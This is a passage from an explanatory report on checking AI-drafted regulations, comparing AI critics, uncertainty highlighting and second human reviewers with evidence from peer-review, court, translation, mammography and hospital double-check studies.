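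Some of these warnings will be wrong, so most designs include a way of checking them. Bianchi and colleagues had a second model re-examine each warning and discard the ones it judged mistaken. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check in an assistant built for a Los Angeles court. The model first copies out the passages it needs, and ordinary software then searches the case files for each one and drops any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation only after this check, with links to the pages. This removes invented quotations, but a real quotation can still fail to support the conclusion, so someone has to open the page. Court staff and judges make the final decision. In a ministry, the reviewer would accept or reject each warning and send the approver any that depend on policy.

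### What critics find alone

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through 11 AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times didn't turn up any more errors.

The 71% partly reflects how hard Litvak made the test. The systems found his first set of errors too easily, so he replaced them with subtler ones, often made by deleting text. He only spot-checked the errors and the AI scoring by hand.

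Nguyen and colleagues got almost the same result on 24 papers from eight fields, where OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the planted errors. It found 83% of the false claims but only 47% of the small changes to formulas and numbers. The lower rate is worrying for anyone checking a regulation, because one wrong digit can change a fee.

Neither study measured false warnings, but Bianchi and colleagues did when they ran an AI critic on published papers about AI. They checked 316 of its warnings and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They measured its detection rate on different papers, planting 90 errors in copies of five of their own, and it found 60% of them. The critic looked only for clear-cut mistakes such as miscalculations and contradictions, so its precision would probably be lower if it also criticised matters of judgement.

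In a larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 independent scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On average, they judged 82 to 86% of the three AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79% for its worst.

| Study | Texts | Planted errors found | Warnings that were correct |
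|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 71% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers in eight fields | 72% | Not measured |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Papers about AI | 60% | 83% |
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | 82 papers in the natural and health sciences | Not measured | 82–86% |

The scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. One reviewer faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that the CERN laboratory normally keeps internal. A critic might similarly object to a clause that every regulation of its type contains.

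### Missing text

The seven errors that none of Litvak's systems found were all omissions. For example, he deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure the researchers had taken, and no system's output mentioned that some results might be missing.

AI systems struggle to identify missing text even when they can see the original. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best of these models, all now old, averaged 71% on a score that combines detection rate and precision. On changes to software code, no model scored above 40%. Three of the models also looked for inserted lines, and each scored at least 86%. Fu and colleagues suggest that models work by directing attention to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves no text to attend to. When they marked each gap with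 a placeholder, scores rose sharply.

More recent evidence is no more encouraging. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI critics on doctors' notes from which they had removed a fact in the consultation transcript. None of the eight simple critics they ran on their main model could reliably tell these notes from complete ones. The best of the critics that scored each note flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. One of the same designs did better on a Gemini model, flagging about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the complete ones, but it was still much better at noticing added or altered text. The physicians in the 2025 simulation, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both.

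Fox and colleagues had more success when the AI listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the faulty notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught more of the faulty notes (36.9%) but still missed nearly two thirds of them, and it flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

A ministry can use the same method. Helen Moss, the water engineer in the sample checklist, could ask the critic to find and quote each provision on her list. If it quotes one, she can check the page in a minute. If it reports one missing, she should search for it herself, because the AI reviewers in the *Nature* study sometimes reported that a paper lacked something it contained. One of them faulted an air pollution paper for not correcting a known bias, although the paper included an equation for the correction.

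### Fourteen warnings or five hundred

Suppose the reviewer of the hypothetical 200-page regulation has a critic with a 60% detection rate and 83% precision. It finds 12 of the 20 errors and gives about 14 warnings in total (12 ÷ 0.83). At three minutes each, she can check them all in about 45 minutes.

The actual number of warnings would probably be somewhat higher. False warnings come from correct text, so a long document will get more of them even if it has few errors. The critic that Bianchi and colleagues tested gave 53 false warnings in 60 papers, or nearly one per paper. If the regulation is as long as ten papers, it might get about nine. The reviewer would then have 21 warnings, with a precision of 57%, but she could still check them in about an hour.

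Other critics produce far longer lists. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. At that rate, it would make about 510 on the regulation, and checking them would take more than 25 hours. With a detection rate of 71%, it would find about 14 errors, so the reviewer would work an extra 24 hours to catch two more than with the shorter list. Some of the other comments might also be useful, since Litvak's papers presumably had faults of their own, but nobody has checked.

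Real users also complain about poor comments. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, users voted on only 690 of 27,587 comments, and 283 of the votes were negative. An AI system sorted the negative votes by likely cause, attributing 38.5% to false warnings, 17.3% to trivial points and 15.2% to unreasonable demands for detail. With so few votes, these figures can't give the critic's precision, but they show what puts users off. A reviewer who has just read 30 trivial comments may well skip the next one, which could point out a wrong fee.

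This problem seems fixable, because a critic that makes more comments doesn't necessarily catch more. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared their own critic with OpenAIReview on 78 papers. Theirs averaged about seven comments per paper, and an AI judge rated 95% of them correct, significant and well supported. OpenAIReview averaged 19, and 58% met that standard. Each critic raised just over 40% of the good points that human reviewers had made. Someone else should repeat the comparison, because the team was testing its own critic and the two critics ran on different models.

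The reviewer can shorten her list by asking only for errors that she can check against a source, and by having a second model filter the warnings. Reading only the warnings that the critic marks as serious is riskier. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, the people who checked the confirmed mistakes thought 86 of them could matter to a paper's results or mislead its readers, but the critic had marked only 62 of those as serious.

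### Shared blind spots

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so a critic may overlook the errors an AI drafter is likely to make. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. When both reviewers were AI systems, the two criticisms made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% when both were human. Part of the difference may come from limiting each AI review to five criticisms, which probably led each system to choose the most obvious ones.

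Several AI critics can find more errors than one. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 83.3% of the errors between them, 11.7 percentage points more than the best model alone. But using more critics also gives the reviewer more comments to check. Litvak's 11 systems made more than 3,600 comments, including duplicates, to find 93 errors. AI systems also helped create the planted errors in both studies, which may have made the errors unusually easy for AI systems to notice. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could have made their detection rates too high.

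An AI critic can help a human reviewer without catching every error, as long as it catches some that she misses. Suppose a regulation has 20 errors, and she and the critic each find 12. Together they find about 17 if their misses are independent, but only about 14 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

The *Nature* study suggests that people and AI systems notice different things. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. The three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. An approver who replaced her human reviewers with AI critics would therefore miss many valid objections.

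### What critics do for human reviewers

A critic with a high detection rate is of little use if reviewers ignore its good warnings or accept its bad ones. The trial by Worledge and colleagues is valuable because it measured the reviewers' decisions. If someone sued over a debt never responds, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Los Angeles court staff have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 default judgments and found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

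They then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Everyone had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cited the relevant pages. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took 25.9% less time.

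| What the students checked | Correct without the assistant | Correct with it | Clear gain in accuracy? | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the creditor sued in time | 78% | 88% | Yes | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | Yes | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | Yes | 31% |
| Later owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | No | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | No | 7% |
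| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | No | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | No | 24% |

The three clear gains were all in facts that a student had to find in a file averaging 55 pages. Checking a fee against a long schedule is similar work, so a critic might help there too.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Only five of the seven requirements had claims that failed them. Across those five, students without the assistant caught 67 of 89 defects, while students with it caught 75. The number of sound items they wrongly rejected fell from about 130 to 70. Sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly 1.8 to 2.4, so the assistant seems to have made students better at telling good claims from bad ones. The evidence that they caught more defects is weaker, because six of the extra catches concerned a single requirement.

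Court staff might gain less from the assistant than the students, who were new to the work. But they might gain more, because they have less time and no explicit checklist like the one the students used. A new regulation is also less predictable than a debt claim, which has to meet the same few requirements every time. The evidence on working professionals is thin. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2025 test with four software lawyers, which found large time savings but didn't measure any change in accuracy. They plan a year-long study in the court itself.

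Earlier research had mixed results. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 critic CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In the Los Angeles trial, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance.

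Jain and colleagues also summarise experiments with AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. For example, one might argue that the evidence supports annual inspections of water pipes and the other that it doesn't, each quoting the regulation's background papers. Debate helped only when the debaters knew things that the judge didn't. A minister who hasn't read the 200 pages would likewise know less than the debaters, but these early experiments didn't involve ministers or official texts.

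### Reviewers who stop looking

A reviewer given a list of an AI critic's warnings may check only those and overlook errors the critic missed. She may also accept the critic's mistakes. In the Los Angeles trial, students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they followed some on points that students without the assistant got right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem on questions where an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but didn't clearly help when it was wrong.

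How much a critic helps depends on what it shows the reviewer. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked people recruited online to judge whether AI-generated sentences were accurate. People who saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence relied on the AI too much. People who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The best arrangement let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people who could see its evidence. This arrangement was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

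As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. Professional reviewers might reach that point sooner. The Los Angeles assistant showed its verdict and accuracy still rose, so hiding the verdict isn't always necessary. A department could test the critic on its own staff with and without the verdict, and repeat the test once they are used to it.

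The simplest precaution is for the reviewer to read the draft and note the errors she finds before she opens the critic's list, much as participants in the carbohydrate experiment did better when they chose first. But this gives up much of the time the critic could save, and a busy department will be tempted to skip it.

An AI critic may also check less when it expects few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested one on short drafts in which nine lookups were enough to catch every error. When the researchers told it that 3% of the drafts were faulty, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when they told it the true figure of 30%. A reviewer therefore shouldn't tell a critic that a draft has already been checked and is probably fine.

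## Marking the passages most likely to be wrong

Software can also colour the words in a draft that it rates most likely to be wrong, much as a spell checker underlines misspellings. These marks usually lack the explanation an AI critic would give, but a reviewer can take them in at a glance. They can single out one fee in an ordinance that ChatGPT wrote entirely, whereas marks showing AI authorship would cover the whole text.

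### What the marks measure

Software can decide what to colour in several ways, and none of them measures truth directly.

| Basis for the mark | What it measures | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | How predictable each word was to the AI system that wrote it | A false statement in a familiar phrase |
| Repeated answers | How often the system answers differently when asked again | A mistake it makes every time |
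| Matching against a source | Whether the documents supplied support the statement | A mistake copied from an outdated document |
| Predicted edits | How likely an editor is to change the words | A mistake that editors usually overlook |

A language model gives a probability to every token it could write next, and software can mark the tokens in a draft that had a low probability. But the probability reflects what usually follows in similar text, so a fluent false statement can have a high probability. Many cities have a "Heavy Industrial" zone, so ChatGPT probably rated those words as likely, although Kingsland reportedly has no such zone. And once a draft gives a wrong fee on page 40, the same wrong fee has an even higher probability on page 150, because the model can copy it.

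Correct statements can have low probabilities. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "born in 1879 in Ulm", which is accurate but hard to guess word by word. A regulation is full of dates, names and section numbers, so marking low-probability words could flag many of them whether they are right or wrong.

Comparing repeated answers avoids some of this trouble. If ten attempts at an inspection fee produce $50, $25 and $75, the system is probably guessing, but a statement that comes out as "Heavy Industrial" all ten times looks safe. Zhang and colleagues built an add-on that reads a model's internal activity and predicts such disagreement without repeated attempts. It ranked unstable claims above stable ones about 91 to 94% of the time. But they scored each claim by how many of the model's other answers failed to support it, so a mistake the model makes consistently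 counts as safe, and the result can't show what share of factual errors the add-on would mark.

Matching the draft against a source is closer to what a human reviewer does. In Kingsland, it could have marked the $50 inspection fee as well as "Heavy Industrial", if no document supported the amount.

*SHAM-Bench* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many errors marks can cover. A language model was prompted to mark false or unsupported passages, and its marks at least partly covered 7,542 (74.9%) of the 10,066 that human annotators had identified. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes by the annotators. Excluding those would raise the coverage to about 89%, but that figure depends on one language model's assessment that another was right. Most of the remaining misses were overgeneralisations or unsupported details.

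A department could instead train a model on its saved drafts to predict which words its staff will change. But the model would also learn to skip the errors they miss. Nobody removed Kingsland's $25 annual charge before the vote, so the city's edits would not have trained a model to mark a similar charge.

### Experiments with marked text

In several experiments, marks have helped people find errors, but the researchers usually had an advantage in placing the marks that a ministry would lack. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three pieces of faulty code written by Codex, a now-obsolete AI system. Each programmer had ten minutes per piece to fix one without marks, one with marks on improbable tokens, and one with marks on tokens that people were likely to edit.

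| Marks shown | Average time | Tests the code passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% |
| Improbable tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% |
| Likely edits | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the likely-edit marks than with the probability marks. They were also faster with the likely-edit marks than with no marks, but that difference was only marginally significant. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The probability marks often fell on correct code, and one programmer saw so many that they became "noise".

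To make the likely-edit marks, the researchers took code that six other programmers had already fixed and marked whatever at least four of them had changed. A ministry can't do this with a new regulation unless it first pays six people to correct the draft.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested coloured marks on 120 people who used an AI search tool to choose between pairs of cars. In the last task, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car. Only 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw doubtful figures in red and 58% of those who also saw the more probable figures in green. Many people who saw red marks asked the tool again, but most of the others didn't.

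That is a large benefit, but the researchers had set up the last task so that the wrong figures would have low probabilities. If the tool had given a wrong figure a probability above 50%, the figure would have appeared in green. The model was GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

More recent evidence comes from professional translators, whose work is closer to checking a regulation. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts into Italian or Dutch. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as altered numbers and statements turned into their opposites. Six translators saw no marks. The others saw marks based on an error-detection model, the translation system's own uncertainty, or changes that earlier translators had agreed on.

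Translators corrected 16 to 20% more of the planted errors with the marks than without them, though the marks didn't make them consistently faster. Most said the marks hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so users' opinions are a poor guide to what works, as they are with review forms.

The marks based on the system's own uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors, but this probably overstates how well they would catch the system's own mistakes. People inserted the planted errors by hand, and the system is likely to assign a low probability to words it didn't choose, whereas it makes its own mistakes with words it rated as likely enough to write.

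An AI system can also express doubt in words. In a 2024 experiment, an AI search tool answered eight medical questions, half of them wrongly. People who saw its answers with no expression of doubt got about 64% of the questions right. When half the answers, chosen at random, began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people got 73% right. People with no AI tool got 74%.

The doubts were random, so they probably helped only by making people more suspicious. Suspicion helps when half the answers are wrong, but much less when only 2% are. Wording matters too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", but 84% of the time when it began "I'm pretty confident it's".

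### Errors in unmarked text

A reviewer may assume that someone has checked any passage without a mark. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels showing an AI's confidence. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had verified its answer, so she "wouldn't need to do that". In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources slightly changed how people saw a chatbot, but the effect vanished once they learned whether its answer was correct. A reviewer usually has to decide what to check without knowing which passages are correct.

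In breast cancer screening, marking suspicious areas may lead people to miss problems in unmarked ones. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places on mammograms (breast X-rays) for a person to examine. Patterson and Kunar (2024) report in *The message matters* that people who use such software miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when it fails. They suggest that marks on the image capture attention and may make the problem worse.

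*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* distinguishes cancers that readers never noticed from those they noticed but dismissed. A mark can direct a reader to a place she skipped, but if she has already looked at something and judged it harmless, she may need evidence to change her mind.

The warning should partly apply to official texts. People tend to miss things that appear only rarely. Cancers appear in fewer than 1% of screening mammograms, and someone looking for 20 errors among 1,000 statements faces a similar problem. But she reads the page in order, so she will at least see the unmarked statements, even if she doesn't look them up.

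The experiments with text only hint that marks can make people stop looking for other errors. In one piece of code that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, the only likely-edit mark was on an unwanted zero. Deleting the zero was enough to pass the tests but left the code wrong in one special case. Three of the nine programmers who saw the mark submitted that incomplete fix, compared with two of the 11 who saw no marks. These numbers are too small to show that the mark caused the difference.

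In the translation study, the Dutch translators who saw marks changed about a third less text than those who didn't, and they concentrated their changes on the marked words. The Italian translators who saw marks changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't. Ratings of the finished translations showed no clear harm in either language. Some translators noticed that the marks had missed errors and went back to checking every sentence. Checking everything protects against relying too much on the marks, but it also loses any time the marks might save.

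### How many errors the marks must cover

Whether marks help overall depends on their coverage, the share of the errors that lie in marked passages. The reviewer of the invented regulation finds 12 of its 20 errors unaided. Suppose that marks raise her detection rate from 60% to 90% in marked passages but lower it to 30% everywhere else. If the marks cover c errors, she can expect to find:

0.9c + 0.3(20 − c)

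If the marks cover 12 errors, she finds 13.2 on average (10.8 marked and 2.4 unmarked), slightly more than she would without marks. If they cover only eight, she finds 10.8 (7.2 marked and 3.6 unmarked), fewer than she would without marks. Marking makes no difference to the average when it covers ten errors, half the total.

For other detection rates, the break-even coverage is:

(u − n) / (m − n)

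Here u is her detection rate without any marks, m is her rate in marked passages, and n is her rate in unmarked passages once marks appear elsewhere. If u is 60%, the result changes a good deal with the other two:

| Detection in marked passages | Detection elsewhere | Errors the marks must cover to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 30% | 50% |
| 75% | 30% | 67% |

These rates are invented, and a department would have to measure its own. The 74.9% coverage in *SHAM-Bench* would be enough in every row, but that figure may not hold for regulations.

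Errors of omission make the test harder to pass, because software can't mark a missing provision. Suppose the regulation also lacks five necessary provisions and, generously, that the reviewer would normally notice 60% of those too. The marks that covered 12 of 20 errors now cover 12 of 25, or 48%. She would find 14.7 errors with the marks and 15 without them.

### Choosing and testing the marks

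A department can decide how many statements to mark based on how much time its reviewer has. If she has ten hours for looking things up, she can check 200 statements, so the software should mark the 200 most doubtful. If those contain 12 of the 20 errors, marking another 200 might cover only three more and would take her another ten hours to check. Marking the whole regulation would cover every error of commission but wouldn't show her where to look.

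Green marks for text that seems safe are probably not worth adding. In the car experiment, 58% of choices were correct with red and green marks, compared with 53% with red alone, a difference that could easily be chance with about 40 people in each group. A green mark on a confident mistake would also give the reviewer a reason to skip it.

The marks should appear after the first reading, as should an AI critic's list. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared people who saw marks from the start with people who searched the image first. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. Few people used the marks when they had the choice, so a department should require a second look with the marks showing.

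In the example, reading the draft before seeing the marks could keep the reviewer's detection rate at 60% in unmarked passages. She would then catch 14.4 errors (7.2 + 7.2) even if the marks covered only eight, compared with 10.8 when the marks appear from the start. The gain would shrink if she skimmed the first time because she knew she would see the marks later.

Reviewers should also know how often the marks fail. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that telling people beforehand about the detection software's drawbacks made them less dependent on it without reducing its benefits. A note above the draft could say that the marks missed eight of 20 errors in the last test.

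Linking each mark to evidence may also help. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which an AI's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with explanations that contradicted themselves. A mark on a fee could link to the fee schedule, or to another page where the draft gives a different amount.

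To measure coverage, a department can run the software on old, uncorrected AI drafts whose errors it now knows, then count the share of errors marked and the share of text marked. Mistakes the AI made are a fairer test than mistakes inserted by hand. The sample should include errors found only after the drafts were signed, because errors that reviewers caught earlier may also be easier for software to find.

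One document is not enough to measure coverage reliably. If the marks cover 12 of 20 known errors, the true coverage could plausibly be from 36 to 81%. If they cover 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67%, just above the break-even point in the example. The department also needs to time its reviewers and measure their detection rates with and without marks, because the break-even point depends on how they behave. Until it has those figures, it should show marks only after a full first reading, when poor coverage does less harm.

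## Adding a second reviewer

Even a reviewer who reads the whole draft before seeing any marks will miss some errors, so a department may ask a second person to check it. Many organisations already require two people to approve anything important, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. In the hypothetical 200-page regulation, a second reviewer could catch more than half of the errors the first one missed, or none of them.

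### What four-eyes rules are for

Banks apply the principle through a control called maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and the bank's software holds it until another employee, the checker, approves it. The maker therefore needs an accomplice to steal, and if she types £50,000 instead of £5,000, the checker has a chance to notice.

Having a second person check each payment discourages theft even if he rarely finds anything, because a dishonest preparer can't be sure he won't look. It also catches mistakes, because he only has to compare one amount with one invoice. An AI-drafted regulation is a harder case. The drafter is usually honest, and the errors could be anywhere in 200 pages, so the second person has to find them before he can reject them.

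Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by Blue Note Logic, an organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of the European Commission's examples of such a system is software that identifies someone, without their active involvement, by comparing a CCTV picture with a database of pictures from the internet. The rule need not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

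Like a bank's checker, these two people have a single question to answer, which is whether the pictures show the same person. But "separately" doesn't clearly forbid the second person from knowing the first one's decision, and the evidence suggests that knowing it can make the second check much weaker.

### What two reviewers should catch

The first reviewer of the invented regulation misses eight of its 20 errors, or 40%. If the second reviewer is equally good and his misses are independent of hers, he will miss 40% of those eight on average, so 3.2 errors will get past both.

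In practice, he will probably miss more of them, because errors that are hard for her are often hard for him. Engineers who estimate how often people make mistakes in places such as nuclear plants call their field human reliability analysis, and Swain and Guttmann (1980) wrote a handbook for it. The field has a standard formula for two people whose work is highly dependent. If the first person has missed something, the second person's chance of missing it rises from N to:

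(1 + N) / 2

With N at 40%, he misses 70% of the errors she missed, and 5.6 errors get past both reviewers. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses gives the same result. The formula is a rule of thumb for industrial work, so it shows how much dependence could matter, but we can't use it to predict what two lawyers will miss in a regulation.

Each reviewer may also put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. One likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because others share the job. If each reviewer finds only 37% of the errors because the other one is there, the pair will miss about eight of the 20 errors (0.63 × 0.63 × 20). They will then catch no more than one careful reviewer would have caught alone, although the department has paid for two reviews.

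| Who reviews | Errors each finds (of 20) | Errors nobody finds |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 12 | 8 |
| Two, independent | 12 | 3.2 |
| Two, highly dependent | 12 | 5.6 |
| Two, independent, each finding a quarter fewer | 9 | 6.1 |
| Two, independent, each finding 37% | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Two, highly dependent, each finding a quarter fewer | 9 | 8.5 |

Loafing by itself cancels the benefit of a second reviewer only if it is severe. But moderate loafing combined with high dependence makes the pair slightly worse than one person working alone.

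### Whether people relax

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant, which included checking an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. People with sole responsibility fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, compared with about 85 for those who believed that a crewmate was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's result counted.

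The two members of a pair together covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone did. They would have covered about 137 if both had worked as hard as the people with sole responsibility and had chosen independently what to check. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The automated system never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked and could not show whether pairs catch more errors.

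Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) did include failures. People who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than individuals. People who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards did about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.

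In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) found larger gains. People searched simulated breast X-rays for a hidden letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. Pairs found 71% of the letters when neither inspector saw the other's marks, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two independent inspectors of that ability would be expected to find 65%, so there was no sign that people made less effort when paired.

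The pairs also spent about twice as long on each image, and the study didn't test whether one person with twice the time would have done as well. A department with money for a second reviewer should consider giving the first one more time instead, particularly if she has been skimming. But more time won't help her much with errors she doesn't know enough to recognise.

In a second experiment, Cymek showed the second inspectors marks that a partner had supposedly made. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9. People working alone did not differ significantly from the second inspectors in time spent, but both they and the first inspectors raised more false alarms. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's comments may also become more reluctant to add new ones.

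In the last quarter of the images, where the supposed partner had stopped marking anything, pairs in this experiment found 67% of the letters and people working alone found 36%. These figures don't show how many errors people overlook on a page that someone else has already marked.

An earlier study by Cymek and Manzey, summarised in the 2024 paper, found much more loafing among second inspectors who had other tasks to do and could see a reliable partner's results. An official who reviews a regulation between meetings is probably more like those inspectors than like someone who searches for an hour without interruption.

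Conte and Jacobs (1997) studied routine error-checking in *Redundant systems influences on performance*. According to Cymek, participants who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, while those who checked after a less reliable colleague did not. A second reviewer may therefore check less carefully when the front page carries a respected lawyer's signature than when it carries a mediocre lawyer's.

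The first check may also come from a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the rest checked boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot's marks were perfect for three quarters of the experiment, and then it missed five defects. Students who saw its marks found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

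The two groups spent similar amounts of time and looked at similar shares of each board. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked without paying full attention, which a timesheet wouldn't have revealed. The students may have loafed or trusted the marks too much, and the experiment can't separate the two.

In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, some on proofreading. None found that two people detected more errors than one. Most of the studies were of only fair quality, and the review predates Cymek's 2024 experiments. Together, the evidence suggests that a second person can help a great deal, but that organisations shouldn't assume this will happen.

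### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that this lowers error rates. Most of the comparisons in the review did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*.

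For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, according to Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026). The nurses nearly always made the required second check, but rarely independently. Often the second nurse was "primed", meaning she knew something about the first nurse's result before she checked.

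Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check, and double checks took 6.4 minutes on average. The nurses did not choose at random which doses to check twice, so those doses may have been riskier to begin with. Even so, the result is a warning for departments where the second reviewer opens a file full of the first reviewer's comments.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one checker and 2.12 with two. That is a 29% reduction, close to the 30% that the highly dependent second reviewer achieves in the example. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

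Results also depend on the kind of error. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* cites a study in which a single check caught 54% of wrong vials and a double check caught all of them. For doses that were wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%. Anyone who reads the label can notice a wrong vial, but catching a wrong dose requires recalculating it. A wrong fee in a regulation is more like a wrong dose, because someone has to look up the correct fee to catch it.

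Staff may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* warns that a recorded double check may not have been independent. Two signatures on a regulation therefore don't prove that both signers checked it.

### Estimating how many errors remain

If each reviewer keeps a separate list of errors, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

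Suppose each reviewer finds 12 errors, and nine errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer found nine of the second reviewer's 12, or three quarters. If she also found three quarters of all the errors in the regulation, her 12 errors imply a total of 16:

total errors ≈ (first list × second list) / errors on both = (12 × 12) / 9 = 16

The two lists contain 15 different errors (12 + 12 − 9), so the estimate implies that only one remains. But the regulation has 20 errors, so five remain.

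The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the reviewers' findings are independent, and they aren't. If they were, the lists would share 7.2 errors on average, and the formula would give the right answer of 20. Anything that makes the reviewers find the same errors, such as discussing the draft or one seeing the other's comments, increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

The same thing can happen even if the reviewers never speak. Suppose ten of the errors are easy and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other ten are hard and each reviewer finds 30%. On average, each reviewer will still find 12 errors. Both will find the same nine (8.1 easy and 0.9 hard), and both will miss five, nearly all of them hard. Keeping the reviewers apart can't correct for this, because the overlap arises from some errors being harder to find than others.

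An approver can therefore take a high estimate seriously, but a low one shouldn't reassure her. If the reviewers found 12 errors each and only four were the same, the formula would give a total of 36 errors, including 16 that neither reviewer found. She would then have good reason to send the draft back, unless the reviewers had been looking for different things. But if the formula gives only one remaining error, there could easily be five.

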